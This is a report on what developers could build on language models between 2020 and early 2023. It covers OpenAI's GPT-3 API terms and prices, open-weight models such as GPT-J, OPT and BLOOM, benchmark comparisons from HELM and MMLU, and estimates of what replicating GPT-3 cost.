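# What could be built on language models before strong open weights: 2020 to early 2023

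## The models of 2020 to early 2023 and who could use them

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, an American AI company, began selling access to it in June 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which made it more than a hundred times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI did not release those parameters, so customers sent text to the company's servers and paid for the reply. For more than two and a half years, the models that anyone could download were either much weaker than GPT-3 or too large for most people to run. That changed in February 2023, when Meta, the parent company of Facebook, released LLaMA, a family of smaller and better models.

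The years before LLaMA matter to the argument over open releases of AI models because they are probably the closest case available to a world in which the major developers have stopped publishing theirs. They show what everyone else could still build when the best model they could download was well behind the frontier. The case is messy because the terms for using GPT-3 kept changing, and so did the list of models outsiders could download.

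### Terms

A *base model* is a language model trained to predict text from a large corpus, with no further training for a particular task or for following instructions. A model has *open weights* if outsiders can download its parameters (also called weights) and run them on their own machines, even if the licence restricts what they may do with them. OpenAI instead offered *API access*, in which the customer's software sends requests to the owner's servers through an application programming interface, under the owner's terms, and the customer never holds the weights.

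*Trailing actors* are the companies, research groups and individuals that cannot train a frontier model and depend on what others provide. Their position depends on *downstream capability*, which is what a system can do once someone has adapted a base model to a use. A *cheap enhancement* is a gain from prompting, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), tools such as a calculator, or retrieval of relevant documents, at a small fraction of the cost of training the base model. In *few-shot prompting*, the user puts a few worked examples in the model's input without changing its weights. *Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good answers, so that the model does what people ask. *Imitation* is training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, so developers can use API access to a closed model to improve an open one.

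A *GPT-3-like model* is a dense text-predicting model that took at least 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in every prediction. A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) the model is trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The *open-closed lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

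### OpenAI's terms for GPT-3

The API opened on June 11, 2020 as a private beta. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Revenue would pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that few besides larger companies could have benefited from downloading them. And OpenAI could cut off harmful uses of the API, which it could not do once the weights were published. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, the beta was free for the first two months, but only customers OpenAI considered qualified could join.

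In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. But OpenAI (2020) said the deal did not change access through the API, and a Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Microsoft could therefore build the model directly into its own products, while everyone else outside OpenAI worked through the API.

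Developers in the beta had to pass a production review before launching each application. OpenAI asked how open-ended and how risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Programs that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt were a particular concern. OpenAI staff told the forum user Cents that anyone who served outputs to more than five people, even inside one company, had to request a review. Later in the thread, staff said the process was quick, usually taking one or two business days. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that by March 2021 more than 300 applications had gone live, and that developers had to add safeguards such as rate limits, user verification or a human in the loop. OpenAI prohibited some uses entirely. The February 2021 entry in the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026)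 rules out generators of tweets and Instagram posts.

For most of the period, the public products that ran on GPT-3 were those OpenAI had approved, so a catalogue of them is a lower bound on what developers could have built with the model.

OpenAI loosened the restrictions in steps. On November 18, 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, which did not include Cuba, Iran or Russia, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). The company continued to review applications, and it published a list of banned content that covered political campaigning, adult material, spam and malware. According to the changelog, developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 25, 2022, and no longer had to register their applications from November 9.

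Changing the model itself took longer to become generally available than changing its input. OpenAI's launch notice had already advertised training on a customer's own examples. Its *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, from around mid-2021, let every API user fine-tune the three smaller models, Ada, Babbage and Curie, but users had to fill in a form for Davinci, the largest. Each new run started again from the base model. In December 2021 OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) extended fine-tuning to all customers. The customised model still ran only on OpenAI's servers, so a customer who lost access to OpenAI's service also lost the model.

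Price was another barrier to using OpenAI's API. TNW's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* listed the plans that followed the free beta in October 2020: $100 a month for two million tokens (about 3,000 pages of text) or $400 for ten million, with extra charges beyond those limits. These plans worked out to 5 and 4 cents per thousand tokens, respectively. TNW thought this was more than most hobbyists could afford, though a free trial let them experiment for up to three months.

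In the summer of 2022, Davinci cost 6 cents per thousand tokens. *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*, an OpenAI forum post by Angela (2022), announced a cut to 2 cents from September 1, excluding fine-tuned models. The smaller models had always been much cheaper, and Curie's price fell from 0.6 to 0.2 cents. The largest proportional drop came on March 1, 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* priced gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, at 0.2 cents. That was a tenth of the price Willison gave for the previous top model in *OpenAI*, and a thirtieth of Davinci's price the summer before.

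### What anyone could download

The table lists the main downloadable models, each in its largest version. The memory figures are calculated at two bytes per parameter, the usual storage format, and exclude the extra memory needed to run the model.

| Model and developer | Weights released | Parameters | Training tokens | Licence | Real conditions of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | about 1 trillion | Apache 2.0 (commercial use allowed) | Free download; 22 GB |
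| GPT-2, OpenAI | November 2019 | 1.5 billion | no count published; 40 GB of web text | modified MIT (commercial use allowed) | Free download; 3 GB, an ordinary gaming card |
| GPT-Neo, EleutherAI | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | about 420 billion | MIT | Free download; 5 GB |
| GPT-J-6B, EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | about 400 billion | Apache 2.0 | Free download; 12 GB, a high-end gaming card |
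| GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | about 470 billion | Apache 2.0 | Free download; 40 GB, a data-centre card or several smaller ones |
| OPT-175B, Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | corpus of about 180 billion; schedule over 300 billion | non-commercial | On application, for researchers; 350 GB. Versions up to 66 billion free to download |
| BLOOM-176B, BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | about 366 billion | RAIL (commercial use allowed, listed uses barred) | Free download; 352 GB |
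| GLM-130B, Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 130 billion | about 400 billion | non-commercial research | On application; 260 GB, or about 65 GB compressed |
| LLaMA, Meta | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion (1 trillion for the 7- and 13-billion versions) | non-commercial research | On application; 130 GB, or 26 GB for the 13-billion version |

EleutherAI, which produced three of the nine, was a volunteer collective that set out to reproduce GPT-3. BigScience was an international research workshop. A few other text generators were also available. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists Megatron-11B, the Chinese model PanGu-α at 13 billion parameters, and Meta's FairSeq models, also up to 13 billion. However, the published code for Megatron-11B did not work. Meta also released sparse models, which use only part of their parameters at each step, with as many as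 1.1 trillion parameters in total, but Black and colleagues judged that no public sparse model matched a dense model with 10 billion parameters.

Parameter counts also give a misleading picture of the choice OpenAI's customers faced. OpenAI did not confirm the sizes of its API models, but Black and colleagues followed an estimate of 350 million parameters for Ada, 1.3 billion for Babbage, 6.7 billion for Curie and 175 billion for Davinci. By that estimate, GPT-J-6B was an open counterpart to Curie, which sold for a tenth of Davinci's price. A developer with a simple task and a small budget might have chosen between those two without considering Davinci.

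Licences narrowed the choice for companies. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) offered the largest model to academics, to people in government and civil society organisations, and to industry research laboratories. The smaller versions needed no application, but *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, and *ConMeZO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning that used the 1.3- and 13-billion-parameter versions, both list OPT's licence as non-commercial. A start-up therefore could not have used OPT-66B in place of GPT-3, although The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* counted it among GPT-3's open-source competitors. Between February 2022 and February 2023, a company that wanted to sell a product built on one of the generators in the table could use GPT-NeoX-20B and the smaller models in its family, or BLOOM if it could find the hardware.

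### Open models that were already strong

Only one kind of base model lacked strong open versions in these years. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is of another kind, used for reading text. It learns by guessing hidden words in a sentence from the context on both sides. A developer adds a small output layer, trains the whole model on labelled examples, and gets a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative or finds the passage that answers a question. RoBERTa-large, Meta's improved version, has 355 million parameters, small enough for a modest graphics card, and *ConMeZO* lists it under the permissive MIT licence. T5 can also write its answers out as text, though it worked best after fine-tuning on the specific task.

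The open models did at least as well as the closed ones on such tasks. A fine-tuned T5 scored about 89 out of 100 on SuperGLUE, a set of reading and inference tests, against about 72 for GPT-3 with few-shot prompts. The comparison favors T5, which had trained on thousands of examples of some of these tasks while GPT-3 saw a few dozen at most, but it is the relevant one for a company that already has the examples.

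Trailing actors lacked a strong general-purpose text generator with open weights, one that could draft, summarise, converse or take on an unfamiliar task from a short description, with no labelled data. Algolia, a search company and early GPT-3 customer, claimed in OpenAI's publicity that GPT-3 answered complex natural-language questions four times as often as BERT did. This is weak evidence because it comes from a customer quoted in the seller's announcement, but one would expect GPT-3 to outperform BERT on such questions.

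In 2020, a company that wanted to sort support tickets had essentially everything it needed, but one that wanted software to write the replies had to use GPT-2 or wait for access from OpenAI. Research that compares only text-generating models does not show this difference. For example, Black and colleagues left out T5 because their test method assumes a model that predicts text strictly from left to right.

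### Three regimes

From June 2020 to March 2021, a strong generator was available only through OpenAI's API. Outsiders who wanted weights could use GPT-2, which had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The queue for the API was long, and OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by September 2020. Its separate programme for academics also had tens of thousands of applicants, and began with what OpenAI called a "very limited number".

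Weak open generators were released next, between March 2021 and April 2022. ETCentric's *OpenAI and EleutherAI Foster Open-Source Text Generators* (2021), a digest of press reports, rated GPT-Neo about equal to the least sophisticated version of GPT-3. GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B came closer to the full GPT-3, but by the 6ND estimate even the larger of them took only about 6 × 10²² operations to train, a little over half of what a GPT-3-like model requires. During the same months, OpenAI dropped its waiting list and opened fine-tuning to everyone. A team that built something new at the end of 2021 may therefore have relied on either the open models or the wider access to OpenAI's, and we can't tell which from the date alone.

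From May 2022 the obstacle was hardware. OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B all pass the 10²³ mark, and the first two match GPT-3 in size. But a model of that size has 350 GB of weights, which need at least five of the 80 GB data-centre cards that Meta had used for training. OpenAI's old argument that a download would mostly help larger companies proved roughly right. Users with less hardware could compress a model or rent access to one. Tsinghua's researchers showed that GLM-130B would run on four high-end gaming cards when compressed to four bits per parameter. One hosting firm charged 4 cents per thousand tokens for BLOOM when OpenAI charged 6 for Davinci, though The Decoder reported a waiting list there as well. The firm's customers were again using a model through an API, but OpenAI had no say over what they did with it.

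The lag between closed and open models depends on which of these obstacles one counts. If OPT-175B is considered equal to GPT-3, and access by research application is considered open enough, the lag was 23 months from the launch of the API. If the model must also run on a single GPU, the lag was 32 months, until the release of LLaMA.

Meta got there by training small models for much longer. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) argue that a large model may be the cheapest to train to a given quality, but a smaller one trained for longer is cheaper to run. Their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, runs on one graphics card and, by their own account, beats GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Its training took about 8 × 10²² operations, too few to meet the definition of a GPT-3-like model, which shows that compute is only a rough guide to capability. OpenAI's tenfold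 price cut came within a week of the release, so trailing actors got a usable open model and a far cheaper closed one at almost the same time.

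## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. For most of the period, benchmarks were a poor guide to how open models compared with closed ones, because each developer chose its own tests and ran them in its own way. The paper that introduced T5 had no test in common with the paper that introduced the main model of the American AI company Anthropic.

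*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published in November 2022 by a group at Stanford University, filled much of this gap (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). The group ran the same tests on 30 models from 12 organisations. Ten of the models were open, 17 were available only through an API, and the owners of the other three (Anthropic's model and two from Microsoft and Nvidia) gave the group private access. The results show how open and closed models compared three months before LLaMA.

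### HELM's ranking

HELM has 16 core scenarios, each of which pairs a task with a particular kind of text. Nine are question answering. The others cover searching for relevant documents, summarising news, judging film reviews, spotting toxic comments and sorting miscellaneous texts. HELM gave every model the same prompts, with five worked examples where they fitted, and ran each test three times with different examples.

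To rank the models, Liang and colleagues compared each one with every other model on every core scenario and calculated a win rate:

win rate of a model = comparisons in which it was more accurate ÷ all its comparisons

A model with a win rate of 0.5 is as likely to win as to lose against a random opponent on a random scenario. The clear winner was text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Win rate ignores margins, so the model's 0.4-point lead on one test of factual recall and its lead of about 26 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, each count as one win over the runner-up.

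text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons. Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model came second, and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model came third. Four of the ten models that won at least 55% of their comparisons were open: OPT-175B, which was the best open model, OPT-66B, GLM-130B and BLOOM. All four were released in or after May 2022. The older GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B won less than 55%. The same comparison a year earlier would probably have found no open model near the top.

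The gap looks smaller in points of accuracy, with the best open model usually within 5 points of the best non-open one. The exceptions were TruthfulQA, both document-search tests, the exam questions of MMLU, and the closed-book version of NaturalQuestions, which tests factual recall from memory. GLM-130B was the most accurate of all the models at judging film reviews (95.5%) and sorting miscellaneous texts (85.8%), so Liang and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they describe a consistent gap on all core scenarios.

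The 5-point figure favors the open models in one respect, because it is based on the best of the ten for each scenario. A developer who used only OPT-175B would have gotten scores about 10 points lower on MMLU and on toxic comments than one who could switch between open models.

A five-point difference in scores can also be large. When Black and colleagues tested GPT-3 on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the smallest version, Ada, scored 69.0%, and Davinci, with about 500 times as many parameters, scored 79.1%. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the much cheaper Curie scored exactly 5 points lower than Davinci.

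### How much the scoring method matters

Two methods of giving a language model a multiple-choice test are common. The tester can show the model all the options at once, as in an exam, and ask for a letter. The tester can also submit each option separately as a continuation of the question and count the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the likeliest continuation of a short passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when each option was scored separately and 30.2% in the exam format, where guessing would give 25%. A third method, which corrects for how probable each option is on its own, gave 54.8%. HELM's ranking used the separate scoring for HellaSwag, so OPT-175B was only about 2 points behind text-davinci-002.

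The choice of test method can reverse the ranking of two models. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, OPT-175B beat Anthropic's model 58.6% to 55.8% with the corrected method but lost 30.9% to 69.6% in the exam format.

HELM ran MMLU, one of the tests on which open models did worst, in an exam format, with the answer options listed together in the prompt. Liang and colleagues also tried other methods on five open models, and all five did better on MMLU when the options were scored separately. Anthropic's model did best in the exam format. Part of the MMLU gap therefore reflects how well models handle a list of options. A developer could have designed around that weakness, but chatbot users would not have phrased their questions to suit the model.

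Prompt wording also had large effects. With one prompt format, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on a reading test, while BLOOM's score fell from around 60% to 8.5%. On the same test, the original GPT-3 scored anywhere from 38 to 64 out of 100 depending on which worked examples were in the prompt. For most models, changing the examples typically moved results by less than 3 points. But HELM used at most 1,000 questions per scenario, which alone leaves a margin of error of about 3 points either way on a score near 50%, so small differences between models in these tests mean very little.

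### Two gaps

Claims that open models were "behind GPT-3" often merge the gap to GPT-3 as OpenAI launched it in 2020 with the gap to the models OpenAI sold under similar names from early 2022, which had been further trained to follow instructions. The gap to the original GPT-3 was modest on most tests by February 2022 and had nearly closed by that autumn. The gap to the newer models was still very large for some abilities when HELM came out.

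The best evidence on the original GPT-3 before OPT comes from EleutherAI, where Black and colleagues ran their models and OpenAI's on the same tests without worked examples. GPT-J-6B scored about the same as Curie, as its size would suggest. GPT-NeoX-20B was at most about 6 points behind Davinci on 15 of the 16 language tests with figures for both. The exception was TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25.9% and Davinci scored 40.9%.

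Arithmetic results were mixed. GPT-NeoX-20B got 68% of two-digit subtractions right, compared with 58% for Davinci, but only 10% of three-digit additions, compared with 34% for Davinci. With five worked examples, GPT-NeoX-20B's score on those additions rose to 60%. EleutherAI could not afford to run GPT-3 with examples, so its tests do not show whether the gap would have narrowed or widened.

HELM gave every model examples in the prompt. Meta had described OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3 on release, and the HELM results largely support this. The table shows tests on which the HELM results separate the two gaps. Some entries are upper limits because the HELM paper gives exact figures only for the leading models.

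| Test | Original GPT-3 (Davinci) | Best open model | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, sorting miscellaneous texts | 67.5 | 85.8 (GLM-130B) | 66.7 |
| XSUM, news summaries, scored by word overlap | 14 or less | 15.6 (OPT-175B) | 14 or less |
| CivilComments, spotting toxic comments | 53.2 or less | about 61 (BLOOM) | 66.8 |
| Artificial reasoning puzzles in English | 29.4 or less | 29.4 (OPT-175B) | 65.1 |
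| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 16 or less | 16 or less | 35.0 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 36.2 or less | 36.2 or less | 62.0 |
| BBQ, questions that invite stereotypes | 40 or less | 48.4 (T0++) | 89.5 |

The original GPT-3 is not clearly ahead of the best open model anywhere in the table. Only text-davinci-002 leads the best open model by a wide margin, and where it does, it also leads the original GPT-3 by a wide margin.

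The open models' leads at the top of the table are somewhat doubtful. RAFT combines 11 small tasks, and text-davinci-002 did very badly on one of them, deciding which studies belong in a systematic review. If the tasks count equally, that task accounts for about 5 of the 19 points by which text-davinci-002 trails GLM-130B. The summarization scores are even weaker evidence, because Liang and colleagues found that automatic scores largely failed to reflect differences in quality that they could see themselves.

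Instruction tuning surely explains some of text-davinci-002's lead, since Anthropic's model, which had similar training, did nearly as well overall as a model ten times its size. But OpenAI later disclosed that it had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer model for writing code, so the base model had changed too. code-davinci-002 solved 52.1% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 35.0% for text-davinci-002. An outsider who added instruction tuning to OPT-175B would therefore not necessarily have matched text-davinci-002.

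### MMLU up to LLaMA

MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and guessing gives a score of 25%. Early models scored little better than that. Without worked examples, even Davinci was at or near the guessing rate in many subjects.

*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of open models after instruction tuning and listed each one's gain over its base model. Subtracting the gain gives the base model's score. The table combines these base scores with figures from HELM and developers' own papers. The test conditions differ, so only the large differences are reliable.

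| Model | Available from | MMLU (%) | Measured or listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B (open) | October 2019 | 25.2 | Chia and colleagues |
| GPT-3, original | June 2020 | 43.9 | MMLU's developers |
| text-davinci-002 | early 2022 | 57.0 | Liang and colleagues |
| OPT-30B (open) | May 2022 | 27.3 | Chia and colleagues |
| GLM-130B (open) | August 2022 | 44.8 | its developers |
| Flan-T5-11B (open) | October 2022 | 54.5 | Chia and colleagues |
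| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 70.0 | Chia and colleagues |
| LLaMA-13B (open) | February 2023 | 46.2 | Chia and colleagues |
| LLaMA-30B (open) | February 2023 | 57.8 | Chia and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4 | Chia and colleagues |

On these figures, open base models took 26 months to match the original GPT-3 of June 2020, which they did with GLM-130B. They took about a year to match text-davinci-002, which dates from early 2022, with LLaMA-30B. By then ChatGPT scored 12 points higher. Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had tuned on instructions, came within 3 points of text-davinci-002 several months before LLaMA, with only 11 billion parameters. Its base model had scored no better than guessing, so a base model's score is a poor guide to how well a team could make it perform.

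### Code

Neither HELM nor EleutherAI's paper tested open models on writing programs. The main evidence comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI published in July 2021 with Codex, its model for writing code. The model being tested reads a description of a function and writes the function, and automatic tests check whether it works.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

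pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

EleutherAI's open models were better at programming than the original GPT-3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports a pass@1 of 11.6% for GPT-J-6B and 6.4% for GPT-Neo. GPT models of similar size scored close to zero, and GPT-3 itself solved almost none of the problems, according to the summary in *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024), a paper promoting a rival model. EleutherAI's models presumably did better because 8% of their training data was code from GitHub.

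The open models were far behind Codex, though. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt, while GPT-J-6B only matched a Codex model with 300 million parameters, a twentieth of its size. With 100 attempts at each problem, GPT-J-6B solved 27.7%, but that many attempts help only a user who has tests to identify a working solution.

GPT-NeoX-20B did slightly better, scoring about 15% in later tests by other researchers. CodeGen, which the software company Salesforce released in March 2022 with up to 16 billion parameters, was the first open model to match the 12-billion-parameter Codex. Salesforce reported 29.3% for the version specialised in Python, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 34.6% for a 16-billion-parameter CodeGen. A version trained on several programming languages scored 18.3%. Open models therefore lagged the published Codex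 by about 8 months, much less than for general text.

But OpenAI had since built a stronger model, code-davinci-002. Liang and colleagues found that it solved about 10% of APPS, a harder set of programming problems, compared with 2.6% for the 12-billion-parameter Codex. Other researchers have measured code-davinci-002 at around 47% on HumanEval, a score that no open model up to and including LLaMA reached. The survey gives 23.7% for the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, below what Codex had scored in 2021.

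Open models first passed OpenAI's code-davinci-002 in June 2023, when the 15-billion-parameter WizardCoder scored about 57%. That was about 15 months after code-davinci-002 appeared. Meta released Code Llama, a family of coding models, two months after WizardCoder. The survey lists 43.3% for a Code Llama model with 13 billion parameters and 69.5% for a fine-tuned one with 34 billion.

Papers report quite different HumanEval scores for the same model. The survey gives about 22% for the second-largest LLaMA, while Chia and colleagues' figures imply 14%. The gap between GPT-J-6B and Codex is too large for this variation to affect the comparison, but the exact month in which CodeGen caught up is less certain.

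### What fixed prompts leave out

HELM tested models with a generic prompt and five examples. Many companies that built on open weights would have fine-tuned them on far more data, which can produce very different results. T5 did worse than guessing on HELM's film reviews, but after fine-tuning it beat GPT-3 on the reading tests of SuperGLUE. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that T5 was not designed for such prompts. They also suggest that the small GPT-J-6B, which ranked poorly in HELM, may still suit many uses because it is easy to fine-tune.

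On one of HELM's two document-search tests, text-davinci-002 scored 39.8 on a measure of how near the top it ranked the right passage, and every open model tested scored below 33.1. HELM could not run five of the ten open models on this test because they did not supply the probabilities the test requires. Specialised search systems had already reached 45, so a company building a search engine had little reason to use any of these models.

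The accuracy ranking also leaves out running costs. In HELM, the original GPT-3 cost $20 per million tokens at OpenAI's prices. OPT-175B needed 5.6 hours of GPU time for the same amount of text, on machines with eight data-centre cards each, so it was cheaper only for someone who could get such cards for less than about $3.60 an hour and keep them busy. The break-even price for GPT-J-6B against Curie was about $1.40 an hour, but GPT-J-6B ran mostly on ordinary gaming cards. The smaller open models could save a developer money, but a developer who chose OPT-175B over GPT-3 probably had another reason, such as control over the model.

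HELM left out Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla because its researchers had no access to them, so the gap between open models and the frontier was probably larger than HELM found. Hardly any outsiders could use those models, however, so their omission matters less for judging what outsiders could build. HELM also left out the open models Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, which were released too late to be included. All the tests were in English, which put BLOOM and GLM-130B at a disadvantage because much of their training was in other languages.

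### Where open models lagged far behind

In programming, open models trailed closed ones by a wide margin from July 2021 until after LLaMA, although CodeGen matched the smaller Codex in 2022. In multi-step reasoning and mathematics, the large gap opened only in 2022, when OpenAI's newer models also pulled well ahead of the original GPT-3. Open models were weak at recalling facts from the start, and LLaMA was the first open base model to match text-davinci-002 on MMLU.

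The better open models of 2022 were level with OpenAI's, or close to it, at sorting texts and judging sentiment. They were slightly behind at choosing plausible continuations.

Benchmarks provide the least evidence about drafting and conversation, the abilities that trailing actors most lacked in open form. HELM has no test of marketing copy or email, although start-ups were already selling both. Its closest test is a small trial in which paid raters judged headlines that six models wrote to support a given claim. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how well the headline supported the claim, OPT-175B averaged 3.8, the original GPT-3 3.6 and text-davinci-002 4.2. OPT-175B's headlines also looked significantly more like real ones than the original GPT-3's did. By the end of 2022, an open model had caught up with the GPT-3 of 2020, at least for short pieces of writing, and OpenAI's newer model was moderately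 better than both.

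## Attempts to replicate GPT-3

Benchmark scores measure how good the open models were, but not whether the people who relied on them could have trained a better one. Training another GPT-3 required expensive hardware, engineers with rare experience, and a reason to spend the money while OpenAI was selling access by the token.

### Cottier's case studies

The main evidence is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts that Ben Cottier wrote in late 2022. This report uses his definition of a GPT-3-like model. Cottier studied nine models in detail. Seven, including GPT-3, met the definition, and two were clearly weaker. He spent about 500 hours on the project, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

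OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind, Google's sister company, finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months later. An equally good model with downloadable weights, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months to appear. The seven months cover only the time a rich competitor needed to train a model, since DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021. The 23 months also include about four that Meta spent on evaluation and publication after it finished training in January 2022, about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

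OPT-175B also barely counts as matching GPT-3. Cottier allowed a gap of up to 2% on shared benchmarks, and OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 of them. He calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and under a stricter one, the first model to match GPT-3 would have been GLM-130B in August 2022 at the earliest.

Cottier found 13 GPT-3-like models up to September 2022. He is 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, no academic group, very small company, independent group or state laboratory publicly developed one on its own. Every known developer was a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or a partnership that included such a company.

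However, some of these companies were fairly small. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised a reported $34.5 million, trained the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1-Jumbo by around June 2021. Cottier judges it similar to GPT-3. AI21 sold access to the model through its own API but did not release the weights for download.

### What the training cost

The table gives Cottier's estimates, with his 90% intervals in brackets. Neither OpenAI nor Meta had published what it spent.

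| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute including trial runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The $1.7 million estimate is the best supported of the cost figures because Meta disclosed its hardware. Meta used 992 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre cards, and Cottier puts the training time at 33 days. His estimate therefore implies a price of around $2.20 an hour for each card, over about 786,000 card-hours. Google's undiscounted cloud price was $2.93.

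The figure for GPT-3's final run is much less certain, as its interval shows. Experts quoted in The Next Web's *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* put GPT-3's training cost at up to $27.6 million, more than double Cottier's central estimate but within his interval.

The totals that include trial runs are largely guesses. Cottier assumed that a whole project uses about three times the compute of its final run, with a range of two to five, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. EleutherAI's published hours for GPT-NeoX-20B imply a multiple of only 1.5, though its members had already trained several similar models. Cottier got the team sizes by counting the contributors listed in the papers. He warns on the cover sheet of the study's database that the data are incomplete and that his sources are not always the most reliable.

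### Compute first, talent second

Cottier concludes that access to compute was the biggest obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model and that expertise came second. He estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (90% interval: 3 to 81 times). Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, so data was a minor expense.

Salaries understate the second obstacle, because few people had done this work before. Cottier thinks a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. He also offers a simple formula for how skill and money trade off:

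budget = K × Q × c × D ÷ U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and c is the list price of renting hardware, per operation. D is the fraction of that price the team pays. U is the fraction of the hardware's top speed that the team achieves, and K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run.

For GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ operations on A100 cards, Q × c is about $0.8 million. A leading laboratory that owns its hardware (D = 0.3), runs it at half its top speed (U = 0.5) and uses only twice the compute of its final run (K = 2) would need about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents cards for a year (D = 0.63), runs them at 30% of top speed (U = 0.3) and uses five times the compute of its final run (K = 5) would need almost $9 million.

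Cottier estimates that by May 2022 only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million of compute (range $0.5 million to $5 million), while a group of about four people with some experience would have needed about $10 million (range $3 million to $30 million). He is 70% confident that this is roughly right. The formula treats a team's skill as a few fixed numbers and leaves out how long the project takes, so the dollar figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

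### EleutherAI

EleutherAI's members had almost no money for their attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Google gave them free use of its AI chips, but not enough of them for a model of that size. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, then provided GPUs for free because it wanted someone to test its hardware and wanted to learn what customers would need to train large language models. EleutherAI had 96 A100 GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, and one member, Sid Black, did most of the work.

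Black and colleagues reached 117 trillion operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, training the 20-billion-parameter model took about two months. Training GPT-3 required 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken about 320 days on the same GPUs.

The team had no compute to spare for mistakes or experiments. Developers normally try many values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Black and colleagues could not do this at full scale, so they chose values between those OpenAI had published for its 13- and 175-billion-parameter models. They write that their settings were almost certainly not the best. They also found a coding error in the model's design too late to restart training, although small tests later suggested it did no harm.

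OpenAI's publications therefore helped EleutherAI even though the weights stayed private. Cottier estimates that copying the settings saved the project about a month. He thinks the lack of good open training code delayed it by two months, and the lack of a ready-made dataset by four weeks. All three figures are best guesses, and the interval for the code delay runs from one to six months.

Cottier counts the project as a failed replication because GPT-NeoX-20B is smaller than GPT-3 and performs significantly worse. Black told him that the team lacked compute more than talent, and Cottier is 65% confident that the team would have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had enough compute. Members of the collective have said that stopping at 20 billion parameters was partly a choice.

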